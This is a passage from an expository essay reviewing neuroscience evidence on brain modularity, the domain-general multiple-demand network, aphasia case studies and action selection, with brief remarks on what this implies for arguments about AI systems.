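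After being turned around until they lose their bearings, adults normally reorient themselves by combining the shape of the room with the color of a wall. In experiments by Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson, adults often failed to do this while repeating recorded speech, much like Cheng's rats, but succeeded while repeating a rhythm. That looked like good evidence for Carruthers, but later experimenters found that adults could combine the two while repeating speech if they had clearer instructions, and that several animals without language could also combine them. Language may help people join information from different modules, but it is unlikely to be the only thing that can.

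Carruthers's later work puts more weight on the mental rehearsal of actions. A person considering whether to climb a wall can activate the motor plan for climbing without carrying it out. The brain uses the plan to predict what the climb would look and feel like, and the resulting images become available to the modules much as a real scene would. One module might predict that the wall will hold and another that the neighbor will be angry, and the person feels some eagerness or dread in response. These reactions make the person more or less inclined to act, or lead them to imagine a different plan. Inner speech is a special case in which the rehearsed action is speaking.

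With this addition, planning needs broadcast images that many modules can use, some way of weighing the modules' responses, and a supply of new ideas to try, but it doesn't need a single reasoner that understands every subject. Carruthers concedes that a new supposition such as "suppose the object has been moved" cannot be the output of any module or set of modules, and he describes his early version of the theory as only moderately massive. This concession matters more to the hopeful argument about AI than the number of modules does, because in his account flexibility comes from what the modules share.

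### Is the dispute about a word?

Much of Fodor's definition has been dropped, and Barrett and Kurzban think the two sides disagree much less than they seem to. They define a module as any functionally specialized mechanism, and they hold that every mechanism can process only some kinds of input. Even the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" applies only to statements of that form, so they count it as domain-specific. They would rather ask what information a system takes in and what it does with it than whether it is a module. They deny that this broad definition makes the idea empty, because claims about particular inputs lead to predictions that can fail. However, if a rule of logic that applies to every subject is domain-specific, the claim that the whole mind is domain-specific no longer excludes much.

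Pietraszewski and Wertz conclude that the debate rests on a confusion between levels of description. People ordinarily describe the mind as containing an agent, a "you" who has beliefs and makes decisions, and Pietraszewski and Wertz see Fodor's modules as the parts of the mind outside that agent's reach. Evolutionary psychologists describe the mind as mechanisms with inputs and outputs, with no agent for a module to be cut off from. Massive modularity then becomes "boringly axiomatic", because a mind could consist only of evolved mechanisms, their by-products and random noise. Pietraszewski and Wertz recommend that evolutionary psychologists drop the word "modularity" and speak of functional mechanisms, and that anyone who still uses the word state which level they mean.

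They also argue that different processes can share components. Making a chair and making a canoe, for example, may both use the same hammer and saw. Mechanisms for two kinds of social reasoning can overlap in the same way, so evidence of sharing does not refute the claim that both exist. This matters for separability because a mind could be massively modular in their sense even if nobody could remove one module without damaging another.

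Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, accepts that the word "module" has caused confusion but thinks a real disagreement remains. Many people on both sides use it to mean a domain-specific mechanism, and natural selection does not guarantee that all evolved mechanisms are domain-specific. Some may handle many kinds of information. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment which mechanisms are domain-specific, and Egeland recommends that they say which of Fodor's features they mean and derive predictions from them.

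One such prediction is that if reasoning consisted of independent domain-specific modules, a person's skill at one kind of problem should reveal little about their skill at another. But people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, which suggests that something general underlies their performance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a defender of modularity can attribute this pattern to components that several modules share. That reply is consistent with Carruthers's theory, but a defender who makes it concedes that much of reasoning depends on common machinery. Test scores alone can't distinguish a general mechanism from a set of shared parts, so researchers need evidence about which parts of the brain people use to solve different kinds of problems.

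## How specialized are the regions of the cortex?

Some parts of the cortex respond far more to one kind of problem than to any other. The best known is the fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain. In 1997, Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues used fMRI to show that it responds much more to faces than to assorted everyday objects. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) mapped the area in 1,053 people in *Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants*, and found that it was two separate patches in 69 percent of hemispheres. People whose face area distinguishes more sharply between faces and objects tend to recognize faces better, according to *Individual differences in cortical face selectivity predict behavioral performance in face recognition*, and their general skill with objects doesn't explain the link.

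Language has a network of regions in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side of the brain. It responds to sentences whether a person reads them, hears them or sees them signed. In the studies reviewed by Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021) in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, it did not respond to mental arithmetic, music or computer programming.

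Other regions respond when people think about minds. In 2003 Rebecca Saxe and Kanwisher compared stories in which a character has an outdated belief with stories in which a photograph is out of date. Both kinds of story require readers to separate the facts from a false representation of them, but only the belief stories involve somebody's mind. Regions near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes responded much more to the belief stories. These regions and a few others are called the theory-of-mind network, after *theory of mind*, psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe and want.

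The evidence for regions that handle intuitive physics is less clear. In 2016 Jason Fischer and colleagues showed people videos of unstable towers of blocks and asked either which way the tower would fall or which color of block was more common. Parts of the frontal and parietal lobes responded more to the question about falling. But these parts overlap considerably with the multiple-demand network, which becomes more active when tasks of many kinds get harder. They may therefore not be as specialized for physics as the face area is for faces.

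### How to find a region in one person's brain

The exact position of these regions varies between people. If researchers average many brains together, two neighboring regions with different jobs can look like one region that does both. They avoid this with a functional localizer, a short scan that finds the region in each person separately. Ivanova and colleagues located the language network in four steps:

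1. Each participant read sentences and lists of pronounceable nonsense words such as "bizby", one word at a time. The sentences and lists were equally long and appeared at the same pace, so the main difference was that only the sentences had grammar and meaning.
2. For every voxel, a cube of brain tissue two millimeters across, the researchers calculated how reliably it responded more to sentences than to nonsense.
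3. They took six broad zones, drawn from earlier scans of 220 people, and picked out the 10 percent of voxels in each zone that showed the difference most reliably. These voxels were that person's language regions.
4. They measured how the chosen voxels responded when the same person did a different task in separate scans.

The last step needs new data because scans are noisy. Some voxels will seem to prefer sentences by chance, and choosing the top 10 percent tends to include them. Measuring the preference in the same scans would therefore exaggerate it.

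The new task used line drawings and sentences about one person doing something to another, such as a cop arresting a criminal or a criminal arresting a cop. Participants judged whether the event was plausible. In a comparison task of about the same difficulty, they judged whether the drawing or sentence was moving left or right. In the 21 people analyzed, all six language regions responded more during the plausibility task. The network as a whole did so even when participants saw only drawings, though the difference was larger for sentences.

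An fMRI scan can't show that people need their language network to understand pictures of events. Participants might have described the drawings to themselves without this helping them do the task, or activity might have spread to the language network from other regions they were using to understand the drawings.

### What damage and stimulation add

Ivanova and colleagues therefore gave the same drawings to two men with global aphasia, a severe loss of the ability to produce and understand language. S.A., 68, and P.R., 70, had lost most of the language areas of the left hemisphere many years before. Neither could name any of 60 pictures aloud. Yet S.A. judged 91 percent of the drawings correctly and P.R. 85 percent, compared with an average of 96 percent for 12 healthy people of similar age. When asked whether a sentence such as "the cop is arresting a criminal" matched the drawing, S.A.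 scored 61 percent and P.R. 46 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the healthy group scored 98 percent.

The language network is active when people judge these drawings, but people can judge them reasonably well without most of it. P.R. still scored three standard deviations below the healthy average, so losing the network may impair this ability somewhat, although his stroke damaged other tissue too.

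The case for the face area is stronger because evidence from damage and from stimulation supports it. Some people lose the ability to recognize faces after damage to this part of the brain. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described the opposite case, C.K., who had great difficulty recognizing objects after a head injury but recognized faces normally. When he looked at Arcimboldo's portraits made up of fruit and vegetables, he saw the face but not the vegetables.

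Electrical stimulation lets researchers interfere with a healthy region for a few seconds. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated the face area of a patient who had electrodes in his brain as part of his treatment for epilepsy. The patient reported that the face of the person in front of him changed into someone else's, while objects in the room changed much less. Gerwin Schalk's group stimulated face-selective sites in a different patient, who then saw parts of a face on a box and a ball. These experiments involve very few people, but their results are hard to explain if the region is merely active when someone sees a face and doesn't contribute to the perception.

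Researchers have also disrupted part of the theory-of-mind network with magnetic pulses from outside the skull. When Liane Young and colleagues did this near the right temporal-parietal junction, people judged failed attempts to harm someone a little more leniently, as though they gave less weight to what the person had meant to do. The participants could still reason about intentions. The evidence for the physics regions comes almost entirely from scans.

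### Arithmetic and reasoning in people with severe aphasia

S.A. and P.R. had already taken part in a study of arithmetic that Rosemary Varley and colleagues published in 2005. They and a third man could not reliably tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man", but they could solve both 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, where the order of the numbers matters in much the same way, as well as sums with brackets. Varley and Michael Siegal had earlier found that S.A. could also pass a standard test of theory of mind, by predicting that someone who hadn't looked inside a container would be wrong about its contents.

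Both men also did fairly well on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning in which a person picks the piece that completes a pattern. On the easier version, S.A. scored 36 out of 36 and P.R. scored 34. On the harder one, S.A. scored 53 out of 60 and P.R. scored 36. Ivanova and colleagues cite other people with severe aphasia who can solve logic problems or compose music. *Recursive Subsystems in Aphasia and Alzheimer's Disease* reports a milder case of the same separation, in which people with Broca's aphasia, who have great trouble producing sentences, could still say briefly and simply what characters in a picture might be thinking.

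Other researchers doubt that thought survives the loss of language so well. According to the review *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, Juliana Baldo and coworkers gave stroke patients Raven's matrices and a card-sorting test in which they had to discover the sorting rule. Patients who had more trouble understanding and naming things also reasoned worse, especially on puzzles that required relating several features to one another. Arithmetic shows a similar pattern. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports that earlier group studies consistently found the worst problems with numbers in people with global aphasia.

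These group results are weaker evidence than they look, because a large stroke usually damages tissue beyond the language network. If it often destroys nearby tissue that people need for arithmetic, language and arithmetic will be impaired together even if neither depends on the other. Number skills also vary among people with aphasia. In *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia*, four participants with aphasia did well on most of the number tasks, while two were severely impaired.

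A better objection, made in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, is that the patients in the famous cases had mostly lost grammar. They could still match single words to pictures, so they may have kept some inner speech, whereas patients who cannot even match words to pictures reason poorly. This fits S.A. and P.R., who matched 60 and 61 of 66 spoken words to the right picture. The two men are therefore good evidence that a person can calculate and reason without working grammar or fluent speech, but they don't show whether someone could do so after losing the meanings of words as well.

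### Signals that turn up almost everywhere

The localizer selects the voxels that respond most to one category and leaves out any information in the others. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues examined that information. They showed six people pictures of faces, cats, houses, chairs and other kinds of object, and recorded the pattern of activity across the ventral temporal cortex, which includes the face area. They divided each person's data in half and checked whether the pattern for chairs in one half resembled the pattern for chairs in the other half more than the pattern for shoes. It did in 96 percent of such comparisons. The success rate barely fell when they left out the voxels that responded most to the category being tested. They concluded that the cortex represents faces and objects through broad, overlapping patterns, and that even a region that responds most to faces carries information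 about other things.

Defenders of specialized regions didn't dispute the patterns. Mona Spiridon and Kanwisher repeated the analysis and found that activity in the face area was much better for telling faces from objects than for telling one kind of object from another. *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* (Axelrod and Yovel, 2015) also used activity there to work out which famous person somebody was looking at. The defenders' main reply is that an experimenter with a computer can extract information that the brain never uses. The stimulation experiments support this reply, because interfering with the face area affected the perception of faces much more than that of objects.

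Specialization also shows up when people follow a story. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered language models towards one of six subjects, such as numbers or social life, and used them to predict the brain activity of people who were listening or reading. Each model tended to have its biggest advantage in the regions that earlier studies associate with its subject. This held on average in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, though only 12 were individually statistically significant. Steering hardly changed how well the models predicted activity across the brain as a whole. This suggests that regions favor different subjects but are not strictly divided by subject.

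Recordings from mice are stronger evidence against localization, because they track single nerve cells across the whole brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the International Brain Laboratory, in which 12 laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task. Each mouse had to turn a small wheel to move a striped pattern from the left or right of a screen to the center. It received a drop of water for a correct turn, or a burst of noise and a short wait for a wrong one. The probes reached 279 brain areas.

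The researchers then tried to work out what had happened in a trial from the activity of each area alone. Activity in nearly every area was enough to tell whether the mouse had received water, and activity in 81 percent of the areas analyzed was enough to tell how fast it was turning the wheel. Many areas also carried information about which way the mouse would turn the wheel, up to a tenth of a second before the wheel moved. Fewer areas distinguished a pattern on the left from one on the right. The strongest signals about the choice came from below the cortex, in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum.

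Meshulam and colleagues say this rules out the idea that only a few systems produce a given behavior. Their recordings show that signals about the choice reach much of the brain, but they cannot show that each area helps make the choice. In many areas, licking is a simpler explanation for the water signal, since mice lick when they get water and the activity rose and fell in time with the licking.

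### Why a region can carry a signal without being needed

Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, recorded from parts of the cortex during a similar task, then used a laser to silence 52 sites one at a time. Activity rose across the whole upper surface of the cortex just before a mouse moved, but only silencing the visual cortex or one frontal area clearly affected whether the mouse chose left or right. When either was silenced on one side, the mouse behaved as though it could not see the pattern on the opposite side. The regions that deal with movement and touch had the strongest signals of whether the mouse would move, yet silencing them had only minor effects.

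A region may carry a signal that it isn't using for the task. It may receive a copy of a decision made elsewhere, much as an accounts department may receive a copy of every contract the company signs. Someone could learn from the department's files which contracts the company had signed, but burning the files would not cancel any of them. The region may do the same work as another region, so that either is enough. Or it may use the signal to learn for later trials, in which case silencing the region has no effect until then.

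Silencing a brain area may have little effect because other cells take over, so a negative result is hard to interpret. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) showed this in four monkeys that made simple visual decisions, such as which way a cloud of dots was moving, and answered by looking left or right. The researchers silenced a parietal area called LIP on one side of the brain. For the first hundred trials, the monkeys chose the side opposite the silenced area less often. Within about 500 trials this bias had almost gone, although the cells were still silent, so other cells must have taken over. Two earlier studies had found little or no effect of silencing LIP. Jeurissen and colleagues think those studies silenced too little of it, and perhaps gave the rest of the brain time to compensate.

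In the mouse experiment, some of the sites that seemed not to matter might have contributed until other sites made up for them, even within a single trial. That would make the cortex less localized only in the sense that it has spare capacity, and would not mean that every area with a signal about a choice contributes equally to making it.

### Specialized, but only partly separate

The face area and the language network fit the definition of specialization very well, and the theory-of-mind network fits it well. A region or network can be specialized without being the only place that carries information about its subject.

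Encapsulation is much harder to test with these methods, and the existing evidence does not favor it. Kathleen O'Craven and Kanwisher found that the face area becomes active when people imagine a face with their eyes closed, so it can receive signals from memory as well as from the eyes. The language regions respond to drawings that contain no words. Neither result proves that outside knowledge changes how a region processes its normal input, which is what Fodor denied, but both show that these regions are not isolated from other kinds of input.

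Whole networks are easier to separate from the rest of the cortex than single regions are. The cases of S.A. and P.R. come close to a natural experiment in removing a whole network, and both kept much of their ability to reason. Salatiello's typical module does its job without relying on other modules, but the face area does rely on them. Bruno Rossion and colleagues studied a woman who could no longer recognize faces after a head injury, although her right face area was intact and still responded to them. The injury had destroyed another face region, nearer the back of the brain, and the rest of the network was not enough for her to recognize faces.

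## What does the brain's domain-general network do?

People have areas of cortex that specialize in faces and in language, but none that specializes in replacing the coconut milk in a curry or working out why a car won't start. The British neuroscientist John Duncan attributes people's ability to solve such problems to a set of regions he called the multiple-demand network. These regions, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes, become more active as many different kinds of task get harder. The network is domain-general, meaning it serves many subjects and kinds of task, whereas the face area mainly serves one. *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* lists other names for roughly the same regions, including "cognitive control network" and "task-positive network".

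### The same regions for many tasks

Most early evidence for the multiple-demand network came from studies that averaged many people's brains or pooled results from different laboratories, which can blur neighboring regions together. Evelina Fedorenko's group had already found that a widely reported overlap between language and general problem solving in the frontal lobe disappeared when they examined people one at a time. The multiple-demand network might have disappeared in the same way, so Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher looked for it in individual brains in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex* (2013).

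The 40 participants read sentences and lists of nonsense words, and after each one judged whether a particular word had appeared in it. Nonsense words are harder to remember, so the researchers reversed the language localizer and picked out the frontal and parietal voxels that responded more to nonsense words than to sentences. Between 13 and 16 of the participants then did each of six other tasks in an easy and a hard version. In one they added smaller or larger numbers to a running total, and in another they remembered four or eight places on a grid. In a third they named the color of printed words, which is harder when the word names a different color.

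Most of the 18 regions responded more to the hard version in at least six of the seven tasks. The main exceptions were the left anterior cingulate, on the inner surface of the brain, and regions near the front of the frontal lobes. Language regions, often right next to these 18, responded weakly or not at all to the same tasks. Another set of regions, the default mode network, became less active, so hard tasks don't raise activity everywhere.

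Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, drew the network's borders more precisely with scans of 449 people. They divided each person's cortex into 180 areas per hemisphere and compared activity in three pairs of tasks:

- remembering which picture appeared two places back in a series, against watching for one fixed picture
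- judging whether two pairs of shapes differed in the same way, against matching a shape or texture
- doing arithmetic, against listening to short stories

In each hemisphere, 27 areas were more active in the first task of all three pairs. Assem and colleagues call the ten that responded most strongly the core, and the other 17 the "penumbra" around it. When the researchers repeated the analysis on two separate groups of 210 people, they found 24 of the 27 areas in one group and 25 in the other. The third comparison differs from the other two because stories are a different task from arithmetic rather than an easier version of it. But participants heard the arithmetic problems and saw the materials for the other tasks, so the overlap can't come from vision alone.

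Fodor predicted that researchers would find little by looking for where particular kinds of thinking happen in the brain. He was partly right about this network. It has a definite location, but that location is roughly the same whether a person is adding numbers or remembering places on a grid.

### Assembling the steps of a task

Duncan's account of the network starts from the fact that most tasks consist of steps, each with its own smaller goal. The cook who has run out of coconut milk needs something creamy. She looks through the fridge, compares yogurt and cream from memory, remembers that one guest doesn't eat dairy, and tries ground cashews. Each step needs only a few of the things she can see or remember, and she has to put each of those things in the right role, with the cashews as the substitute and the guest as the reason for it.

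On this account, the network keeps the current goal active and selects what the present step needs from regions that specialize in recognizing objects, recalling facts or moving the hands. It combines these pieces, then assembles the next step when the current one is finished. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* describes the result as a "mental program". The network doesn't need to store much information about yogurt, because the specialized regions supply it.

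The network's layout would suit this job. Its core areas lie far apart, close to many specialized regions, yet their activity rises and falls together even when a person is resting in the scanner. The core areas are also more strongly connected to each other than to the penumbra. But a network with a different job could have the same layout, so it is better to test what information the network's activity carries.

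### Activity that follows the task

If the network assembles whatever a task requires, the information in it should change with the task. Duncan calls this adaptive coding. Recordings from monkeys show that many individual frontal and parietal neurons change what they respond to when the animal's task changes. In people, researchers train a program to tell from patterns of fMRI activity which object a person was looking at or which rule they were following. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Rich and Woolgar, 2026) reviews such studies. The network's activity distinguishes objects better when people attend to them than when the same objects are on the screen but irrelevant to the task. When people give a wrong answer, the activity patterns tend to match that answer.

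Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues also examined the order in which brain regions carried information about a task. Participants saw a shape in one of four positions, two on the left and two on the right, and pressed one of four buttons. The color of a central square indicated which of two memorized rules linked positions to buttons. The researchers combined fMRI scans of 30 people with earlier recordings from other people made with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and can track changes within fractions of a second. Visual cortex first carried information about which side the shape was on. Later the multiple-demand network carried the rule and the finer distinction between the two positions on the same side. Participants needed both to choose a button, so this is the order one would expect from Duncan's account.

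The network seems to carry more information about which task a person is doing than about the things the task involves. In *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network* (Shashidhara, Assem and colleagues, 2024), 37 people did three tasks with pictures of faces and buildings: remembering pictures, switching between two ways of sorting them, and stopping themselves from pressing a button when a signal appeared. Patterns in the network distinguished strongly between the three tasks. Patterns in visual cortex, and in frontal and parietal areas beside the core, distinguished best between faces and buildings. Consistent with the widespread signals in the previous section, every cortical area carried some information about both, so the difference is one of degree.

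*Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* (Jackson, Rich and colleagues, 2025) complicates the idea that the network represents a task in the abstract. The researchers asked 32 people to say which of four tones was the highest or which of four lines was the shortest. Participants answered by pressing one of four buttons, following one of two rules that were the same for tones and lines. From activity in the network, the researchers could tell which rule a person was following in either task, and largely the same voxels carried the information. But the pattern for a rule in the visual task did not match the pattern for the same rule in the auditory task. The network is general in that the same tissue serves both tasks, but it does not seem to have one code for the rule.

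All these experiments show what information is present in the network, but there is less evidence that the network uses it. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues cite an experiment that combined fMRI with magnetic stimulation of the network's right frontal region. It showed that this region helps task-relevant information dominate in the rest of the network. The other causal evidence comes from brain damage.

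### Damage and fluid intelligence

Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, which includes vocabulary and other learned knowledge, from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems when knowledge and practice don't help much. People with damage to the frontal lobes often keep a normal IQ, which is puzzling if those lobes matter so much for thinking. According to *Binet's Error*, Duncan explains this by arguing that IQ tests measure both kinds of intelligence and that the frontal lobes matter mainly for the fluid kind.

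Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, tested this in 80 patients whose brain damage was at least two years old:

1. They scanned healthy people to map how likely each point in the brain was to belong to the multiple-demand network (63 people) or the language network (220 people).
2. For each patient, they used the maps to estimate how much of each network the damage had destroyed.
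3. They estimated how well the patient would have done on two tests of puzzles before the damage, based on age and a reading test of earlier IQ.
4. They compared this estimate with the patient's actual scores.

Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence (a correlation of −0.30), but the amount of damage to the language network did not predict this loss (0.04). In another test, patients had a minute to think of words beginning with a given letter. After the researchers removed the part of the score that fluid intelligence explained, damage to the language network predicted worse performance (−0.28), and damage to the multiple-demand network did not. Together, these results form a double dissociation across a group of patients.

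A correlation of −0.30 means the measured damage accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in how much fluid intelligence patients lost. Some of the rest must come from errors in measuring the damage and estimating patients' scores before it. Woolgar and colleagues also left out patients with obvious aphasia, so their results provide little evidence about the effects of losing most of the language network. S.A. and P.R., who reasoned fairly well despite severe aphasia, provide some of that evidence.

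*Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) also linked frontal and parietal damage to lower intelligence in a different group of 241 patients, this time measuring intelligence by the factor common to many cognitive tests. The critical damage included the fibers that connect these regions, which would make sense if the network combines information from different places.

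The main contrary evidence comes from a larger study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, in which Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) gave a set of Raven's matrices to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and 165 healthy people. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy group, and those with damage on the right did worst. Among the 176 patients with scans, neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network predicted the scores. Cipolotti and colleagues conclude that fluid intelligence depends on a mainly right frontal set of regions, not on a network spread across the frontal and parietal lobes.

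This result is less damaging to Duncan's account than it looks, because Cipolotti and colleagues measured the share of each patient's lesion that lay within the network. By this measure, a tiny lesion entirely inside the network scores 100 percent, while a huge one that destroyed far more of the network might score 40. Woolgar and colleagues measured the volume of damage, which is closer to what Duncan's account is about. Cipolotti and colleagues also compared very unequal groups, 153 patients with damage to the network and 23 without. Still, they have good evidence that the frontal part of the network matters more than the parietal part, and the critical regions they identified include parts of the frontal lobe where the network lies.

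### Knowing a rule and failing to follow it

Damage to the frontal lobes can also cause patients to make no attempt to follow a rule that they understand and can repeat correctly. Duncan and his colleagues called this goal neglect. In their test, pairs of letters and digits appear in quick succession, and participants have to read out the letters on one side and ignore the digits. When a particular symbol appears, they should switch to the other side. Some people keep reading from the same side, although they can state the rule both before and after the task. As *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* notes, this also happens to older adults with lower fluid intelligence and no brain injury.

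Duncan proposes that a person turns instructions into a "task model", a working set of the facts and rules that control what they do. The model has limited capacity. According to *Inattention and task switching performance*, the parts of a complicated task compete for space in it, and a part that loses stops affecting behavior even though the person still remembers it. This would explain why people neglect more when the instructions are more complex. It also fits a finding cited in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* that activity in the same frontal and parietal regions increases as people receive new instructions.

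*Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* describes a related mistake. Patients worked out a rule for where a blue circle would appear next on a series of cards. The experimenter then showed them four cards with a red circle that followed a different rule, and told them that these cards were irrelevant and that the old rule would apply again afterwards. When the blue circle returned in a place that fitted both rules, some patients with frontal damage went on to follow the red circle's rule.

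These failures show that a person can remember a goal and still fail to act on it. They support the idea that something has to keep a goal active while a person works. They are weaker evidence that the whole multiple-demand network does this, because frontal damage usually affects other regions as well, and most of the healthy people who neglect goals have no known damage.

### Is it really one general network?

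Several researchers divide the network into parts with different jobs. One proposal is that some regions make brief adjustments while others maintain control for longer, and another is that the right inferior frontal gyrus specializes in suppressing responses. Assem and colleagues found that the core areas group together and that a neighboring "cingulo-opercular" network is largely distinct from them. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues found different timing in the two but count both as parts of the multiple-demand network, so the border is partly a matter of definition. But *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* reports that the activity also shifts somewhat with the type of demand, often into adjacent networks. Assem and colleagues found consistent preferences even within the 27 areas. For example, dorsal parietal areas responded relatively strongly to arithmetic and some frontal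 areas to memory, although all the areas responded to every task.

Another question is whether parts of the network prefer vision or hearing. In *Precise Topology of Adjacent Domain-General and Sensory-Biased Regions in the Human Brain*, making a task harder produced almost identical increases in activity whether the task was visual or auditory, even in individual people. Areas that prefer one sense lie right beside the network, so the two could easily look like one in a blurry scan. *Side-by-side regions in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex estimated within the individual respond differentially* reports a similar arrangement in nine people. One frontal region responded to a heavier memory load whether the person was remembering letters, faces, scenes or words, while nearby regions linked to language and to the default mode network hardly responded to load.

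fMRI can't settle whether the individual cells are general, since it never measures them one by one. *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* raises the possibility that a region serves many tasks because it contains several groups of specialized cells. An office building whose lights come on for every kind of business could house one versatile firm or a dozen specialist ones. The monkey recordings favor versatile cells, at least in part, since the same neurons change what they respond to.

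The simplest objection is that activity in these regions reflects only effort. Harder tasks take longer and produce more mistakes, and researchers who study other functions often treat activity that rises with difficulty as a nuisance to remove, as *Task-induced brain activity in aphasic stroke patients* explains. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that effort or error monitoring could make a network respond to many tasks. But effort poorly explains activity patterns that distinguish two rules of about the same difficulty, or the link between damage to these regions and the loss of fluid intelligence. The patterns and the lesions therefore support Duncan's account more strongly than does the rise in activity that defines the network.

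*Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* offers a rival account of why scores on different cognitive tests correlate. It proposes that each task draws on its own combination of brain networks, and that scores correlate because these combinations overlap. This resembles the defense of massive modularity that appeals to parts shared by several modules. In scans of 60 adults during 12 parts of an intelligence test, the active areas overlapped heavily for every pair of tasks, which a single general network would also predict. The two accounts are hard to tell apart with tests that nearly all use much of the same tissue.

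### What the network means for the two arguments

Specialized regions supply what the multiple-demand network works with, but they seem to account for less of the brain's general intelligence than the hopeful argument suggests. The ability to deal with an unfamiliar problem, which is much of what people mean by general intelligence, seems to depend heavily on the multiple-demand network, whose regions aren't dedicated to any one subject. Those regions are also the hardest to restrict by topic. Removing a person's language network takes away mainly language, but nobody could damage the multiple-demand network in a way that stopped a person from planning burglaries but not dinners.

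The network keeps a goal active and brings specialized regions to bear on it. In the sceptical argument, this makes it an obvious candidate for what turns many parts into one agent, but its role seems more limited than that. In nearly all of these experiments, the experimenter set the goal by telling people which button to press and when. The experiments therefore show how a brain works towards a goal it has been given, but they provide little evidence about where a person's own goals come from, how the brain weighs them, or whether they stay consistent for years.

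Research on patients points to another limit. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) starts from earlier findings that loss of fluid intelligence predicted trouble with several standard laboratory tests of control, but not with a task closer to everyday life. People can apparently lose some of their ability to organize their own affairs for reasons that have little to do with this network. An AI system with a similar general problem solver could therefore take its goals from a user, as Drexler's services do, and have no projects of its own, though whether it would stay that way depends on what else the system contains.

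## How does a specialized brain act as one agent?

The multiple-demand network helps a person work towards a goal, but it doesn't explain why the person pursues one goal at a time. Different parts of the brain register hunger, sleepiness and the plot of a novel, so someone who is hungry, sleepy and halfway through a novel has reasons to do three incompatible things. The person still does one of them, such as getting up to eat. Neuroscientists have proposed several mechanisms that could produce this behavior. Most of them are compatible because they concern different steps: comparing the options, choosing a movement, sharing information and learning what is worth wanting.

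### Putting everything on one scale

A person choosing between eating a sandwich and reading another chapter has to compare two things that have almost nothing in common. Economists usually assume that people put every option on a single scale of value, which they call a common currency. *Representations of Value in the Brain* explains that internally consistent choices require such a scale. Without one, a person could prefer the sandwich to the chapter, the chapter to a nap, and the nap to the sandwich. This cycle can't occur if each option has a single value.

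*Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes an experiment in which Vikram Chib and colleagues looked for this scale. People in a scanner made choices involving money, trinkets and snacks. Activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low behind the forehead near the midline, tracked how much a person was willing to pay, whichever kind of item was on offer. The same region and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, also respond to pleasant smells and attractive faces. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reports that activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracks the rate at which people trade money against attractive faces.

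Other choices fit the idea of a common scale less well. In *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, part of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked the value of financial options, while other regions, including the right temporal-parietal junction, tracked the value of moral options. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* tested people who made decisions for themselves and for somebody else. The only medial prefrontal region with a detectable code for value that held across both was higher up than the one in Chib's study. People may also choose without any common scale. Someone comparing two apartments can reject one because of the rent and never work out what its extra bedroom is worth. The scans are good evidence that one region helps to value many everyday goods, but weaker evidence that everything a person cares about ends up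 on a single scale.

### A switch for actions

Once a person has compared the options, the body still has to do one thing. In 1999 Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the striatum, work as a central switch. Part of their argument was about wiring. If 20 systems competed for the body and each had to be able to suppress all the others directly, the brain would need 20 × 19 = 380 connections. If each had one connection to a central switch and one back from it, the brain would need 40. In their model, selection works as follows:

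1. The output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the circuits that produce movement, like a set of brakes that are normally on.
2. Each system that could use the body sends a signal to the striatum, and the signal is stronger when the need is more urgent.
3. The strongest signal makes striatal cells silence the output cells for one action, which releases the brake on it.
4. A second pathway excites the output cells for the competing actions, which keeps their brakes on.

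Experiments on mice suggest that the striatum is involved in choice. Lung-Hao Tai and colleagues (2012) trained mice to look for water on the left or the right, then used light to stimulate the brake-releasing cells on one side of the brain. The mice chose the opposite side more often, as though they expected more water there.

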